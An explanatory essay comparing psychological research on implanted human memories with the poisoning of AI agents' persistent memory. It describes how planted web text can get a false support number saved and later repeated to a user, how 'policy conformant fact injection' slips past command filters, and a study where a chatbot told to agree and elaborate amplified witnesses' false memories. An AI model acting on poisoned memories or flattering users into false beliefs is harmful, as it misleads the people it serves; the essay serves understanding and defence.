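# Implanted human memories and the poisoning of AI agents' memory

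## How people and AI agents store and recall information

A false memory is a recollection of something that never happened, or that happened differently from how the person remembers it. Since the mid-1970s, psychologists have studied how misleading information can produce such memories. In the usual experiment, people watch an event, receive misleading information about it, and later take a memory test. The misleading information makes their reports less accurate, which psychologists call the misinformation effect.

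AI agents now have a problem that looks similar to implanted memories in people. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, reading email or running code. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. If a false claim gets into those notes, the agent may act on it weeks later as if somebody had checked it. Whether the similarity goes further depends on how each kind of memory takes in, stores and recalls information.

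### Human memory

Psychologists divide remembering into three stages: encoding (the initial learning), storage (keeping information over time) and retrieval (accessing it when needed). Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, adds that the stages depend on one another, so it is often hard to tell which stage an error came from.

Encoding is selective, because nobody can take in everything around them. It also involves recoding, which means converting information into a form that makes sense to the person, and this can add things. In a 1977 experiment by Brewer, people heard or saw a sentence about a karate champion who hit a cinder block. Many later remembered that the champion broke it. According to *State-Dependent Memory*, a review that covers the accuracy of personal memories, omissions, elaborations and outright intrusions already occur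 during encoding, and people keep very little verbatim. The idea goes back to Frederick Bartlett, who studied memory for drawings and stories in the early twentieth century.

Storing a memory leaves a physical change in the brain, called a memory trace or engram. Psychologists cannot read the contents of a trace. They can only test what a person retrieves, so a detail that seems lost may be gone, or the person may lack the right cue to recall it.

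A cue works better the more it overlaps with what the person encoded, and it works badly when it matches many memories. It brings back only fragments, which the person combines with present beliefs and general knowledge to build an account, so psychologists call remembering reconstructive. Noba gives the example of a witness to a bar fight who doesn't remember who pushed first but does remember that one of the men held a door open. Remembering that courtesy may bias the witness's whole account in his favour. Retrieval also alters the memory. Each time someone tells a story with a mistake in it, they strengthen the mistake.

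*Defending the narrative self* discusses the work of Daniel Schacter, who argues that many such alterations to memory are useful because they interpret and update an experience for present needs.

A human memory typically comes to mind without a tag that gives its origin, as Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring*. People infer from the memory's features, such as how much visual detail it has, whether they saw something, heard about it or imagined it. This judgement is called source monitoring, and it can be badly wrong. Until he was about 15, the psychologist Jean Piaget believed that a man had once tried to kidnap him from his pram. Then his former nurse confessed that she had invented the attack. Years later he could still picture the scene and, vaguely, even the scratches on her face. He concluded that he must have heard the story as a child and turned it into a visual memory.

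### An agent's memory, step by step

Without a memory system, a language model can draw on two sources of information, its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. They store general knowledge, such as the grammar of French. The context window is the stretch of text that the model can process at one time. It holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the agent has fetched.

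The context window is temporary. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a widely cited memory system of that name, gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy. In the next session, the user asks for dinner ideas and the assistant suggests chicken. A larger window improves recall within a session, but nothing in it automatically carries over to the next, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

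Persistent memory consists of text or other records that an agent keeps outside the model's weights and can use in later sessions. An engineer can open such a store, find the line about the user's diet and correct it. Nobody can do that with a fact in the weights, because it isn't stored as a separate entry. Lin and colleagues describe one intermediate design, MemT-1.0, in which the learned weights stay fixed and each new memory modifies a separate matrix of numbers. Correcting a fact in that matrix requires evidence about which update produced it.

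Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, reduce the working of such systems to three operations on a memory state M:

- Formation, M′ = F(M, φ), turns recent material φ (messages, tool results, the agent's own reasoning) into candidate memories.
- Evolution, E(M′), merges the candidates into the store, where it may resolve conflicts or discard entries.
- Retrieval, m = R(M, o, Q), selects the memories m that suit the current observation o and the task Q.

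The agent then chooses its action as a = π(o, m, Q), where π is the model's way of turning inputs into actions, o is what the agent currently observes, m is the retrieved memories, and Q is what the user wants. The formula does not require m to include any record of where the memories came from.

**The memory writer.** The component that performs the first operation, and often the second, is usually itself a language model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four occasions on which it writes to memory. Some text may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The system prompt may contain a general policy, such as saving relevant information. The agent may run out of room in its context window and compress the session into a summary. Or it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The model chooses the words of the record in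 every case except the first, where the incoming text dictates them.

In the 2025 version of Mem0, a memory system for AI agents, a language model received each new pair of messages, together with a summary of the conversation and some recent messages, and extracted candidate facts. For each candidate, the system retrieved the most similar stored records (ten in the published tests), and the model chose one of four operations. ADD created a new record, UPDATE added information to an existing one, DELETE removed a record that the new fact contradicted, and NOOP changed nothing.

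In April 2026 the company behind Mem0 gave up most of this. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key information, and deletion sometimes removed facts that a later question needed. The new version only adds records, so if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay in the store. Other developers have kept the older operations. For example, the update tool in *Uni-Mem* (2026), a memory manager from October, replaces a record's text but keeps its ID number. So what happens to a true record when a false one arrives depends on the product.

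**The store.** A designer can keep a verbatim log of the conversation, only the facts extracted from it, or both. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, compared verbatim and extracted storage while keeping the rest of the system the same. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the system answered 43.9% correctly with verbatim passages and 28.0% with extracted facts. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, the figures were 67.4% and 45.4%. However, the verbatim version was worse at declining questions that the conversation didn't answer. Extraction can also score much higher than this. Mem0 reports 92.5% on LoCoMo for its add-only version, but it used a different selection of questions and a different set-up, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

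Summarizing a conversation can remove words that qualify a statement. An gives the example of a programmer who asks the assistant to use type hints (notes in code on what kind of data a variable holds) everywhere. The summary records a preference for type hints but drops "everywhere". A summary could drop "according to an anonymous forum post" in the same way. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026), an analysis of a system that stores conversations verbatim, describes two faults of extraction. The model misses some facts because it cannot know what a future question will need, and it changes wording in ways that make facts harder to find.

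The designer of an agent's memory decides whether each record shows its origin. The example record in Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for developers, has an identification number, a sentence about the user's move, a relevance score, a category, two dates and an empty field for further data. The dates show when the record was stored, but not who made the claim. People can't add the source labels their memories lack, but an engineer could add one to this record in an afternoon. Keeping that label correct while the system merges and rewrites records is harder.

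When a request comes in, the retriever selects a few records to show the model. The common method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and returns the records nearest to the request. Mem0's current version combines this with keyword and name matching. Records that the retriever doesn't select have no influence on the answer, much as a person may hold a memory but fail to recall it without a working cue. Similar records also make the right one harder to find. Mem0 scored 64.1 on the BEAM benchmark with histories of a million tokens (word fragments) and 48.6 with ten million. The company attributes the decline to near-duplicates, among which the system cannot always find the right record. This resembles a cue that matches too many memories, although the overall score doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the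 retriever.

The last component is the **reader**, the model that receives the retrieved records in its context window alongside the request, then answers or acts. It may be the same model as the writer. Dash and colleagues note that language models process their whole input as a single sequence, with no structural separation between instructions and data, and cannot reliably identify which source a passage came from.

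### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

That weakness makes prompt injection possible. An attacker places text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats the text as an instruction. In an ordinary prompt injection, the effect on the model ends with the session because the planted text disappears with the rest of the context, though the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. To influence the agent again, the attacker has to get it to read the text again.

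Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later behaviour. One successful write is enough. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker is an outsider who cannot see the store, edit it or pose as the user. For this attacker to succeed, the agent must write to memory during normal work, the record must contain what the attacker wants, and a later session must retrieve it.

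The two attacks overlap, since a prompt injection can order an agent to remember something. Poisoning can also work without an order. In an attack that Dash and colleagues call policy conformant fact injection, the attacker presents an invented fact as ordinary useful knowledge, and the writer saves it because the system prompt instructs it to save useful knowledge. A filter for suspicious commands misses the attack because the text contains no such command. Timing makes detection harder still, since Lin and colleagues observe that a memory may be planted weeks before it is used, so a check on any single exchange covers only one of the two events.

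### One false detail in two systems

Suppose Anna sees a white van reverse into a parked car and drive off. An hour later, a neighbour who arrived after the van had gone talks to her about "the grey van". Two weeks later, an insurance investigator asks Anna what colour the van was, and she says it was grey.

Anna may have paid attention to the collision and never encoded the van's colour, in which case the neighbour's remark filled a gap. Or she may have encoded white, but now find the later remark easier to retrieve. In both cases, the investigator's question is a cue that fits both the event and the conversation about it, so grey comes to mind and Anna mistakes something she heard for something she saw. She might also remember white but defer to the neighbour. The investigator can't tell from her one-word answer which of these happened.

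Suppose that Ben has an assistant with persistent memory, which already holds the correct support number for his printer, taken from the manual. Ben asks it to find a replacement cartridge, and while searching, the assistant opens a counterfeit help site that lists a "new" support number. The memory writer, which saves facts that may help the user, stores a short note with this number but doesn't record the site it came from. When Ben closes the session, the site's text is lost from the context window. Three weeks later the printer jams and he asks whom to call. The retriever returns the note because it resembles the question, the reader passes on the number, and Ben calls it and reaches a fraudster.

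Whether the correct number survives depends on the design. A writer that can update or delete may have replaced it. An add-only store still contains both numbers, so the outcome depends on which one the retriever ranks higher and how the reader handles the conflict. According to Mem0, its retrieval favours current information. That is sensible when someone has moved house, but here it would favour the false number.

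The manual puts a correct record in the store, just as seeing the van gave Anna access to the truth. Without that record, Ben's case would be closer to that of a person who hears a falsehood about a subject they know nothing about. The misinformation effect concerns people who had access to the truth first, so an experiment on agents that leaves out the correct record tests something else.

### When a likeness is real

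Anna and the assistant both give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. This similarity is weak evidence of a common mechanism, but engineering papers often compare agents' memory with human memory. Chhikara and colleagues, for example, describe selective storage and consolidation as mirroring human cognition. Lin and colleagues are more careful, treating human memory as an analogy that raises the question of which distinctions survive when an agent recalls an experience and writes it down again.

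By a stricter test, a human mechanism has a real counterpart in an agent if the same manipulation changes the same outcome at a comparable stage. One example is a post-warning, which comes after the misinformation and before the memory test. If someone tells Anna that the neighbour arrived late, she goes back to saying white. If someone tells the assistant, when Ben asks his question, that the note came from a counterfeit site, it gives the number from the manual. The manipulation and the outcome correspond, and so does the stage, provided that the store has not changed in the meantime. If an engineer had deleted the false note instead, Ben would also have received the right number, but nobody can perform that intervention on Anna.

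The stage at which a memory error arises is much easier to establish in an agent than in a person. An experimenter can read the agent's memory store to see what the writer saved, log what the retriever returned, replace one record, and ask the same question again from the same starting point. With people, researchers have to compare groups and infer the stage from the pattern of errors.

Recalling an event changes a person's memory of it, but the search tool in *Uni-Mem* leaves the store unchanged, so looking up a mistaken record does not strengthen it. Retrieval could reinforce the mistake only if the agent's answer were then saved as a new record. The current version of Mem0 allows this because it stores the agent's own statements and gives them the same weight as the user's. If agents have a counterpart to the human story that becomes more fixed with each retelling, it would probably come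 from this loop.

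## Experiments that mislead witnesses about details

Anna's story of the white van follows the three stages of a standard misinformation experiment: an event, misleading information and a memory test. In the laboratory, researchers control all three, so they know what each participant saw and which false details that person received.

*Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024) provides a good example of the design. Participants watch a 22-minute excerpt, without dialogue, from a film about a jewellery robbery, and later listen to a recorded summary of it. Some hear, correctly, that the burglars' rope is tied to an umbrella, others that it is tied to a bucket, and others only that it is tied to "an object". The memory test then offers the umbrella, the bucket and two other answers. Each person hears a mixture of true, false and neutral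 details, and the researchers rotate them so that every detail appears in all three versions. To measure the misinformation effect, researchers compare accuracy on the misleading details with accuracy on the neutral ones. They also count how often people choose the false detail.

### The first experiments

Elizabeth Loftus had studied memory for words and concepts before she turned, in the early 1970s, to how the wording of questions affects witnesses' answers. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, using a different verb for each group of nine. The average estimate was 40.8 mph when the question said the cars "smashed into each other", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The students also judged speed poorly, estimating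 an average of 37.7 mph for a crash staged at 20 mph.

The verb might sway a student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph without changing what the student remembered. To test whether it also changed memory, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film with a four-second crash. They asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question, and 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. Among students who had given similar speed estimates, those asked the "smashed" question were still more likely to say yes. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they learn afterwards merge into one memory, and that people then cannot tell the two sources apart. However, nobody had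 mentioned glass to these students before that question, and some may have inferred from the word "smashed" that there was broken glass.

Later experiments misled people about a detail they had seen. *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports five experiments and a pilot study with 1,242 people in total. In the first experiment, 195 students watched slides of a red Datsun that stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign (or, in the other version, the yield sign). For about half the students, this question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes with an unrelated story, they had to choose between a slide with a stop sign and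 one with a yield sign. Students who had read the right name chose correctly 75% of the time, and those who had read the wrong one 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The 34-point gap overstates the damage, because reading the right name also helped people. The fifth experiment had a neutral comparison. Eighty people saw slides showing, for example, a pair of skis leaning against a tree, then read a description that either put a shovel there or didn't mention the object. They were right 70.8% of the time without misinformation and 55.3% with it.

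Hundreds of studies have since used the three-stage design. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a statistical review of 480 of them with 59,079 participants, puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations, which means a typical misled person does worse than roughly 77% of people who received no misinformation. The results vary widely, and about 92% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The effect was larger where the control group remembered the details well, which makes sense because people who don't know the right answer have little accuracy to lose.

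The researchers assign the false details to participants at random, so they can attribute a drop in a group's accuracy to the misinformation. They cannot attribute one person's wrong answer to it, because some people in every control group also choose the wrong detail. The percentages also do not carry over to real witnesses, because most of these participants were students watching slides or films with nothing at stake, and the researchers chose which details to ask about.

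Being personally involved does not seem to protect people from misinformation, however. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2013 experiment in which military personnel went through a very stressful 30-minute interrogation as part of their training. Misinformation they received afterwards led some of them to identify the wrong person as the interrogator, or to report a weapon or telephone that had not been in the room.

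### What happens to the original memory

When someone who saw a stop sign reports a yield sign, there are at least four possible explanations:

- **Overwriting:** the new detail replaced the old one in the memory trace.
- **Blocking:** the trace still holds the old detail, or a separate trace does, but the new detail prevents it from coming to mind.
- **Gap filling:** the person never encoded the sign, or had forgotten it, and the misinformation supplied an answer.
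- **Deference:** the person remembers the stop sign but trusts the questionnaire more, or wants to please the experimenter.

Loftus, Miller and Burns tried to rule out the last two. In one experiment, they told people afterwards that the questionnaire might have misled them, and asked which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong sign, only 12% got both right. Most were therefore probably not hiding a correct memory, although 17 people is a small group. In another experiment, 90 people filled in a diagram of the accident straight after the slides, and 45% drew or named the correct sign. This showed that many people had encoded the sign, but it could not rule out gap filling among the other 55%.

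Gap filling can produce a large effect without changing anyone's memory of what they saw. Suppose that 40% of people remember the skis and everyone else guesses between skis and shovel. Half of the guessers will be right, so the group scores 70%. Now suppose that half of those who don't remember the skis choose the shovel because they read about it. That leaves 30% of the group to guess. Half of them guess correctly, so the score falls to 55%. These scores are almost exactly those from the ski experiment.

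In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza removed this ambiguity with the "modified test". People saw a hammer, and some of them then read about a screwdriver. All of them then had to choose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. Because the screwdriver wasn't an option, people who didn't remember the hammer could only guess, whether or not they had been misled. Misled people should therefore do worse only if the misinformation had damaged their memory of the hammer or their access to it. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between the groups and concluded that misleading information does not affect the original memory.

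Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that a two-option test is too crude to detect a small loss, because so many people guess correctly. They cited a student thesis by William Benzing, who had people divide points among four options according to how sure they were. Misled people did worse even on the modified test, but the effect was much smaller than on the original. Loftus and her colleagues accepted that much of the usual effect may therefore come from people who never encoded the detail.

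Loftus and her co-authors also argued that a memory can blend what people saw with what they were told later. In an earlier study, people saw a green car and later read that it was blue. Asked to pick its colour from 30 strips, some chose a bluish green. McCloskey and Zaragoza thought such people might remember both colours and deliberately choose one in between. Loftus and her co-authors pointed to how firmly people held to these answers, but that is weak evidence, because in the 1978 experiments people became more confident after being told anything about the sign, true or false.

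In a meta-analysis, *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) statistically combined the results of many experiments that used the modified test. They found that misinformation can lower accuracy on that test too. The studies that found an effect had higher rates of correct recognition than those that did not.

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. The effect appeared again. It shrank but did not disappear when participants chose among four options and bet points on their answers, so deference explains only part of it. The researchers then showed people the misleading version before the original event. If people report a false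 detail merely because it is more active in memory, they might be expected to report it in this order too, but the misleading version had no effect. This result fits overwriting or blocking better, because in those accounts a later detail can displace an earlier one but not the reverse. Wiechert and colleagues warn that the changed order might itself have produced the result.

The evidence therefore suggests that gap filling and deference account for a good part of the effect, but that some of it is real interference with memory. Behavioural tests may never establish whether this interference overwrites the original memory or blocks access to it, as Loftus, Miller and Burns acknowledged, because a detail that seems lost may only lack the right cue.

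Reconsolidation, in which the brain stores a memory again after recalling it, is a possible biological mechanism for overwriting. The memory may be open to change during this process. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation*, an article on how magicians exploit memory, states the strongest version of this idea, that each recall stores a new memory and essentially wipes out the old one. It acknowledges that the mechanisms are poorly understood, and notes that recall also helps people learn new information afterwards. Either process could make people easier to mislead after they recall an event, so finding this effect would not show that the old memory was gone.

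With an agent, an engineer can settle most of this by reading its memory store, as in the case of Ben's printer number. Deference is harder to diagnose, because a reader may receive both numbers and still choose the newer one for reasons that the store doesn't record.

### What makes people easier to mislead

**Delay.** In their largest experiment, with 648 students, Loftus, Miller and Burns varied when they asked the misleading question. Of the misled students, 46% later chose the right sign if they were asked straight after the slides, but only 31.5% did if they were asked just before the test. Students asked later had a weaker memory of the sign by then, but the question was also fresher in their minds at the test, and the design did not separate these two effects. The researchers admitted this in a footnote. A fuller design would have needed nearly three times as many people, and their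 colleagues were already upset about how fast the experiments were using up the department's volunteers.

Later work supports both explanations. According to *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), the effect is larger with a long gap before the misinformation and a short gap after it. One reason is that people are more likely to adopt a false detail if they don't notice that it conflicts with their memory, which psychologists call the discrepancy detection principle. The conflict becomes harder to notice as the memory fades.

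A person who notices the conflict may still accept the false detail, deciding that their own memory must be wrong. In 1979 Loftus reported that people resisted blatantly false details, and that encountering one made them warier of other misinformation. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated that study in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, after agreeing their methods with the journal in advance. Neither finding held up, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*.

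**Repetition.** Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which Karen Mitchell and Maria Zaragoza showed people a film of a burglary and a police chase. They then asked questions that mentioned false details, such as a gun the thief did not have, either once or three times. Three mentions misled more people than one, and repetition had a stronger effect when the mentions came in different forms.

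In a study that Stille and colleagues review, people saw slides of a car accident and then read a misleading account of it. They were more likely to adopt its errors if it seemed to come from an innocent bystander than from the guilty driver or the driver's lawyer. In another study, a memory psychologist misled people more than a four-year-old boy did. So people take a source's credibility into account, provided they know and remember who the source was.

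In 2001 Henry Roediger, Michelle Meade and Erik Bergman called the spread of errors from one person's recall to another's "social contagion of memory". *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes Meade and Roediger's follow-up experiments from 2002. A participant and an actor looked at the same scenes and took turns recalling what was in them. The actor sometimes named objects that had not been there. Many participants later remembered these objects, even when the test let them say they had only heard about them from the other person.

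Witnesses can also be influenced by people who aren't present. Cochran describes a 1996 study in which people changed their answers about a story after seeing an invented tally of how others had answered. *Blame Conformity* examines how one witness's false statement can lead another to blame an innocent bystander. It cites real cases in which people repeated a fellow witness's error in legal testimony. In the study, a young adult's false statement led participants to blame the bystander, but an elderly person's did not.

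**Recalling the event first.** Experiments disagree about whether recalling an event before encountering misinformation protects witnesses. Some have found that it does, perhaps because practice at recall usually strengthens memory. Others, by the psychologist Jason Chan and several co-workers, including Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich in a 2009 paper, found that it can make witnesses more suggestible. Stille and colleagues, reviewing the conflicting results, note that the harmful effect had appeared only when the first test asked the same specific questions as the last. One possible explanation is that a question draws attention to a detail, so people learn the false version more thoroughly. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found no significant effect of earlier testing in either direction, but warnings after the misinformation did significantly reduce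 its effect.

### Chatbots that interview witnesses

A chatbot can combine several of these conditions because it can repeat a false detail, sound authoritative and respond to each answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to the memory questions. The other three groups first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

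One group answered in a written survey. Another answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which didn't comment on the answers. For the last group, a language model commented on each answer and was instructed to agree and offer reinforcement. If someone accepted the camera and the car, the model might tell them they were right, add that the camera had probably recorded the car, and praise their attention to detail. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people then reported as true.

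| What happened after the video | Tested at once | Tested a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so talking to a machine was not enough to make people more suggestible. The agreeable chatbot misled people significantly more than both, which points to its feedback as the cause. Chan and colleagues did not test a human interviewer who gave the same praise, so they cannot say whether a language model is more misleading than a flattering police officer. The results also don't show how a chatbot without those instructions would behave.

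After a week, people who had received no misleading questions were also making more errors, and the gap between them and the agreeable chatbot's group had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16. But the chatbot's group was still more confident in its false memories than they were in theirs.

Chan and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a social robot supplied wrong words before a recognition test. People accepted 77% of those words, and the robot misled them about as much as another person did. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe a similar effect in a study where people saw photographs and later saw AI-edited versions of them. Some remembered a woman smiling in the original because she smiled in the edited version.

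### Altered records of one's own statement

In all of these experiments, someone other than the witness supplies the false detail. But when an agent reads a corrupted note from its own store, the note looks like something it recorded earlier. The closest human experiments change people's own answers and then show them the altered versions.

These experiments grew out of research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice when they get something other than what they chose. In the original experiment, people looked at photographs of two faces and picked the one they found more attractive, and the researcher used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Many didn't notice the switch and went on to explain why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

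Stille and colleagues applied this to memory. Fifty-four people watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping and then rated their agreement with 20 statements about it, such as whether the older man wore glasses. While one experimenter kept each participant busy, another peeled off a hidden sticker and changed three of the answers. The participants then explained their answers, including the altered ones, before taking a new memory test.

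People corrected 61% of the alterations, usually because they thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. They accepted the other 39%, and 68% of those answers had moved towards the false version by the final test. Only 19% of answers changed at all when nobody had tampered with them. Even when people corrected an answer, 64% of their new marks lay a little closer to the false answer than their original marks had.

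The 68% needs careful interpretation because people who accept a false answer may already have had weaker memories, which would make them more likely to change their minds anyway. The final test also came minutes after they had defended the false answer aloud, so some may have wanted to appear consistent. Stille and colleagues tried to limit this by changing the question format and asking people to report what they remembered from the film.

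Cochran's experiment avoided the first problem by counting everyone, whether or not they accepted the change. The analysis covered 165 students who had watched a slideshow of a wallet theft and answered ten questions on 15-point scales. Cochran moved three of each student's answers by four points, so a student who had put the thief's height at 5 feet 10 inches might read 6 feet instead. Half the students believed they were reviewing their own answers, and the other half believed they were reading another participant's. When the students answered those three questions again, their answers moved an average of about one point towards the false record. Of the answers that changed, 81.5% moved in that direction. The unaltered answers showed no such drift.

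Cochran and co-workers call this **memory blindness**. It differs slightly from the misinformation effect, because Cochran chose the direction of each change at random, and some changes moved a wrong answer closer to the truth. The experiment therefore shows that a false record can shift people's reports towards it, but doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose.

The false answers had more influence when students thought they came from someone else rather than themselves, but only on one of Cochran's two measures, the size of the change regardless of direction. The supposed source made no difference on the other measure, which counted only movement towards the false answer. Cochran's explanation for the greater influence is that people can catch an error in their own record by remembering what they said, but can't check a stranger's record that way.

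How often that check works depends on the material. In studies that Stille and colleagues review, people accepted only 10% of altered answers about their own past rule-breaking. Results for faces are mixed. When researchers swapped people's choices from a police-style line-up of photographs, one group found that only 2 of 37 people chose differently the next day. In a second experiment by Cochran and co-workers, 54% of those who missed the swap changed their choice of suspect, and 57% of those changes matched the false record.

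Cochran gives three reasons why a witness statement may differ from the witness's memory. The witness may have been unsure and recorded only one possibility, someone may have written the answer down incorrectly, or someone may have altered it on purpose. All three can happen to an agent's notes, and the memory writer can cause the first two without an attacker.

The students who corrected their answers still had a memory of the film, separate from the questionnaire. But if an agent has kept only an extracted note and someone changes it, the agent has nothing from the original session to compare it with. An agent that also keeps a verbatim log of the conversation could catch the change, but only if the retriever returns the relevant passage along with the note.

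## Studies that implant memories of whole events

Someone who hears an invented story about their own childhood has no memory of the event to check it against, much like an agent whose only record of an event is an altered note. The person can only judge whether the story fits what else they know about themselves.

In the early 1990s, psychologists began to study whether suggestion can produce a memory of an entire event. Some psychotherapy patients were reporting newly recovered memories of childhood sexual abuse, and researchers worried that therapists had unintentionally suggested some of them. The experiments with road signs and skis could not answer the question about entire events because they had changed only details of events that people really saw.

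### Lost in the mall

In an early trial by Elizabeth Loftus and Jim Coan, a 14-year-old called Chris read about four events from his childhood and wrote about them every day for five days. Three of the events were real. His older brother had helped to invent the fourth, in which Chris got lost in a shopping mall at age five and an elderly man rescued him. Chris later described the man's blue flannel shirt and glasses. When he learned that one of the stories was false, he guessed that it was one of the real ones.

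Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, then tried a similar procedure on 24 adults. They interviewed an older relative of each participant, who supplied three true events from when the participant was between four and six. The relative also described a typical family shopping trip and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a mall at about that age. The researchers used these details to write a false story in which the child was lost for a long time, cried, met a helpful elderly woman and returned to the family. One participant's story was set in a particular K-Mart, where she had run ahead to queue for a blueberry ice drink.

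Each participant received a booklet containing all four stories, supposedly from the relative, and wrote down what they remembered of each, with instructions to say so if they remembered nothing. One to two weeks later, an interviewer mentioned fragments of the stories as cues and pressed them in a friendly way for more detail. The participants agreed to keep thinking about the events without discussing them with anyone, and had a second interview after another week or two. The interviewer did not reveal the deception until then.

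In the booklet, seven of the 24 participants remembered the false event fully or partly. One later changed her mind, which left six (25%) who remembered it at both interviews. On average, people described the false event in about 50 words and the true events in 138, and they rated the false event as much less clear. Nineteen of the 24 correctly guessed which story was invented, though at least one did so by elimination and went on describing the mall's dressing rooms. Loftus and Pickrell said they had shown only that such memories can form, and did not estimate how many people are susceptible.

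Many children do get lost in shops, so a participant might have been recalling a real incident. Ira Hyman and colleagues therefore suggested rarer events to 51 students, such as knocking a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody remembered these events at the first interview, but 25% did by the third. One student first said "I have no clue" but soon described an outdoor wedding and getting yelled at. Hyman proposed that people combine the suggestion with what they know about weddings in general or about their own past.

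### The replication

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the original study with 123 participants in Ireland, after publishing their analysis plan. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought they might once have got lost in a shopping centre. Trained coders found a false memory in 15% of participants at the booklet stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. Most of the memories at the second interview were partial, meaning that the person recalled at least some element of the event, and 8% of participants had a full memory.

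The participants' own accounts differed. Just before the researchers revealed the deception, 14% (17 people) said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% said they believed it had happened but didn't remember it. Eight of the 17 had already reported a memory in the booklet, before anyone interviewed them. Some of those eight may have been recalling a real incident that their relative had forgotten.

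Murphy and colleagues also showed interview extracts to 1,006 members of the public, who acted as mock jurors and had no warning that any event was false. The jurors thought the speaker remembered the mall event in 39% of cases, although only 12% of those speakers said they remembered it. Even when the speaker neither remembered the event nor believed in it, jurors concluded that it had happened in 58% of cases. In the published extract, the interviewer refers to the event as a fact, so the jurors may have been trusting the interviewer as much as the speaker.

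### The dispute over rates

In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) recoded 423 transcripts by a single standard so that they could compare the studies. A report counted as a false memory if the person accepted the event at least moderately, added something to the suggested story, described some mental image of it and did not end by denying any memory of the event. By this standard, 30.4% of participants had a false memory, and about 22% had a fairly complete one. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it, and 10% gave vivid descriptions but said they were not remembering.

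*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) makes the most detailed case against high rates. It separates three judgements that the word "memory" can cover: believing that an event happened, having an experience of recollection such as a visual image, and being confident that the image is a true record. For example, a woman may know from photographs that she visited New York at age two without recalling anything about it. Brewin and Andrews count something as a full memory only if it includes both the recollection and the confidence. They cite a study in which two-thirds of people seemed to say that they remembered film of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, though no such film existed. Closer questioning showed that 80% of these people were expressing a belief rather than a recollection.

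Across 22 sets of results from implantation studies, Brewin and Andrews found that an average of 47% of participants reported some recollection, including vague images and speculation. An average of 15% had clear memories that they held with some confidence, but that figure comes from only eight sets of results. In those eight, the broader rate averages about 33%, so the stricter definition cuts the rate by roughly half, rather than by the two-thirds that comparing 47% with 15% would suggest.

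They give several reasons to think that even 15% is too high. Participants were often only moderately confident in memories that researchers had classed as clear. Studies that told people to imagine the event recorded more false memories, but the participants' own ratings of belief and memory were no higher, which suggests that researchers sometimes mistook a description of an imagined scene for a memory. Parents also forget events or never knew about them, so some memories counted as false may have been real.

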